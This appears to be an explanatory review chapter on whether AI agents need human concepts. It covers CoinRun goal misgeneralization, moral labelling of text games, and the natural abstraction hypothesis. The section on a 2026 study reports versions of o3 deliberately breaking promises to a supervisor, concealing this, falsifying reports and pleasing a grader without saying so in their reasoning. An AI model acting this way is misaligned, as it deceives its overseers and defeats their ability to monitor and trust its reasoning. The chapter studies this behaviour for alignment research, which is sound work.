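An agent can also learn the wrong objective without interpreting anyone's words or behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

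The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, and the agent learned the apparently easier one. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, but in pursuit of the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization.

An agent's score can look like partial success even when the agent isn't pursuing the intended goal. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin when it passed nearby.

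Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of their agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates rose near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through in all 114 cases, although it would have stopped there if it had been following these estimates. The part that chose actions had learned to go right and the part that estimated reward had learned to associate the wall with reward, but neither had learned to value the coin.

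Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem, so fixing it didn't require a human concept of a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could learn to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. Varied examples can partly substitute for a shared concept, provided the designer knows which features need to vary.

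Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why this is hard. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines, and the reward didn't indicate that colour was incidental.

### Adding moral judgement to a text game

Text games may award points for behaviour that people would condemn. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morally significant events in 25 Infocom games, including theft, injury and acts of kindness. Each label has a severity from 1 to 3. For example, attempted theft is 1, theft is 2 and murder is 3. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. TextQuests later based its harm scores on such labels.

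The researchers tested whether a language model's moral judgements could restrain CALM, the agent that chooses among commands suggested by GPT-2. They used RoBERTa, which they had trained on short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. It read each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and rated how immoral it was. If the rating passed a threshold, the system lowered the command's Q-value:

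Q′(o, a) = Q(o, a) − 10

Suppose an agent chooses between "kill lizard", with a Q-value of 12, and "north", with a Q-value of 8. The softmax formula gives a 98% chance of killing the lizard. If RoBERTa flags that command, its Q-value falls to 2 and the chance falls to about 0.2%.

The table shows averages over all the games, each played from five different starting positions. The immorality score is the total severity of actions that harmed others in a single playthrough, and progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent earned.

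| Player | Immorality | Progress | Immorality per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among CALM's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with RoBERTa's judgements | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CALM with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

RoBERTa's judgements lowered the immorality score by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and the score fell in 22 of the 25 games. Using the true labels instead nearly eliminated immoral actions, so much of the remaining harm came from RoBERTa's mistakes. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of questions correctly on a hard test of moral judgement, and it received each command without a description of the situation, which often determines whether taking something is theft. The agents also made little progress, so these results don't show whether the method would work when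 finishing a game requires harm, as it did in some of the expert walkthroughs.

The moral concepts here belonged to RoBERTa. CALM could still give killing the lizard the highest Q-value, and the penalty prevented it from acting on that. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each immoral action. Even with the true labels, this only reduced the immorality score to 1.26, compared with 0.13 when the labels lowered Q-values directly. A larger reward penalty might have done better, but correct moral information didn't guarantee moral behaviour.

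### Understanding a promise and breaking it

The main objection to relying on shared concepts is that an agent can understand a concept and still not act on it, just as people who lie usually know what a lie is. For example, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data showing that a grader, the program that scores a model's answers, rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4". It evidently knew what "odd" meant, since it deliberately chose an even number.

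The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests more systematically whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on the preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate.

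Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The researchers ran this experiment on versions of o3 from early and late in its reward training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
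|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Misunderstanding can't explain the 87%, because the late version usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In one example the researchers selected, the model's reasoning included "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then broke the promise and didn't tell the supervisor. The late version had broken its promise at a similar rate before reading any of the documents, so believing that finishing earned reward changed its behaviour little, whereas believing that honesty earned reward made it keep its promise more often.

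The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to avoid bad consequences. Other results make it less likely that the late version had simply absorbed the documents better. Across 14 tests of harmless choices about coding style, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training progressed when they conflicted with a fictional European law or with what users or developers wanted. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

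The evidence comes from a single training run, and these versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a model that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. Still, the experiment shows that a model can keep its understanding of honesty through reward training while its honesty comes to depend on what it thinks earns reward. This differs from the ALFWorld agents' trouble with "novel", because better use of word meanings would help an agent find the book but wouldn't make the late version of o3 keep its promise.

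### Whether capable learners converge on human concepts

Some researchers hope that capable AI systems will form most human concepts without being taught them. John Wentworth proposed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his work, summarises it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If that is true, aligning an agent might largely mean finding the right concepts inside it and connecting them to its goals.

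*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind. Neural networks contain many structures that people can interpret, and different networks develop similar representations.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove when one agent can be certain that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model of the world. They treat a concept as a hidden variable that explains why two observations are related. It must meet two conditions:

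- **Mediation.** Once you know the variable, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the variable from either observation alone.

Suppose a text game describes a garden and an attic, and each description shows whether it is day or night. Apart from the time of day, the details of one place reveal nothing about the other. The time of day then meets both conditions.

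Suppose Bob explains the connection between the two descriptions with a different variable. If he knew its value but was still unsure of the time of day, he could learn the time from the garden description, and so learn something new about the attic. His variable would then not explain the whole connection. So any variable that does explain it must determine the time of day, however strange Bob's concepts are otherwise.

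The guarantee holds only for concepts that meet both conditions. Bob could use the whole garden description or the whole attic description as his variable, since either one trivially explains the connection between the two. A concept is certain to have a counterpart in his model only if he can work it out from each description separately.

These conditions limit how far the theorem applies to reward-trained agents. It assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the observations, but DRRN learns to predict points rather than descriptions, and the CoinRun agent had no need to predict where the coin would be. The theorem fits pretrained language models better because they learn to predict human text. Even then, the agents must agree on how to divide the world into separate observations, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a suitable variable doesn't always exist. The temperature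 of a gas is a good example of such a variable, but nobody has shown that "promise" or "fairness" is one.

There are also reasons to doubt the broader hypothesis. One line of criticism, which includes the post *Abstractions are not Natural*, holds that useful abstractions depend on the observer. For example, an agent trained to score points and a person looking for light may need different summaries of the same cellar. Even people who study the same world can end up with incompatible concepts. Rane and colleagues give the example of followers of Aristotle and Newton, who meant such different things by "motion" that they couldn't have discussed it productively. Further reward training might also move an AI system's concepts away from human ones. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a large amount of such training could reshape a model's representations in ways that documents written before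 it couldn't describe.

Even if concepts converge, this could help or harm safety. Højmark and colleagues call "user", "developer" and "grader" natural abstractions that any capable model has good reason to learn. A model that has learned all three can understand whom it is supposed to serve, but it can also identify the grader and try to please it instead.

### Instructions, goals and readable reasoning

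An agent can follow a fixed set of instructions without human concepts by learning a separate response to each one. When the wording or the situation is new, it needs something closer to shared concepts, because it must work out what the person would count as success. It has to represent the person's concepts but doesn't have to adopt them, just as the successful observer understood the walker's mistake without making it. This ability is necessary for following open-ended instructions, but the broken promises show that it isn't sufficient.

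Shared concepts make it easier to state a goal, but they aren't strictly necessary. A designer can use rewards and varied examples instead, as the CoinRun fix shows, but has to anticipate which cases will matter. This quickly becomes impractical for broad goals such as not harming others. Hendrycks and colleagues needed six months and a team of skilled annotators to label about 400,000 lines of code in 25 small worlds. An agent that understood "theft" as people do would need far fewer examples, and people could correct it in a sentence. They would still have to make sure that it acted on the correction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't guarantee this. Rane and colleagues point out that it works on behaviour, and that its effect on a model's concepts is uncertain.

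Shared meanings matter most directly for reading an agent's reasoning. Researchers could recognise the plan to deceive the supervisor because the model used "promise" and "deception" in their ordinary senses. Language drift could have obscured that plan. People could try to translate unfamiliar terms, but they would need a way to check the translation. Even someone who understands every word can miss why an agent acted, because its reasoning may leave that out. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of cases the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it.
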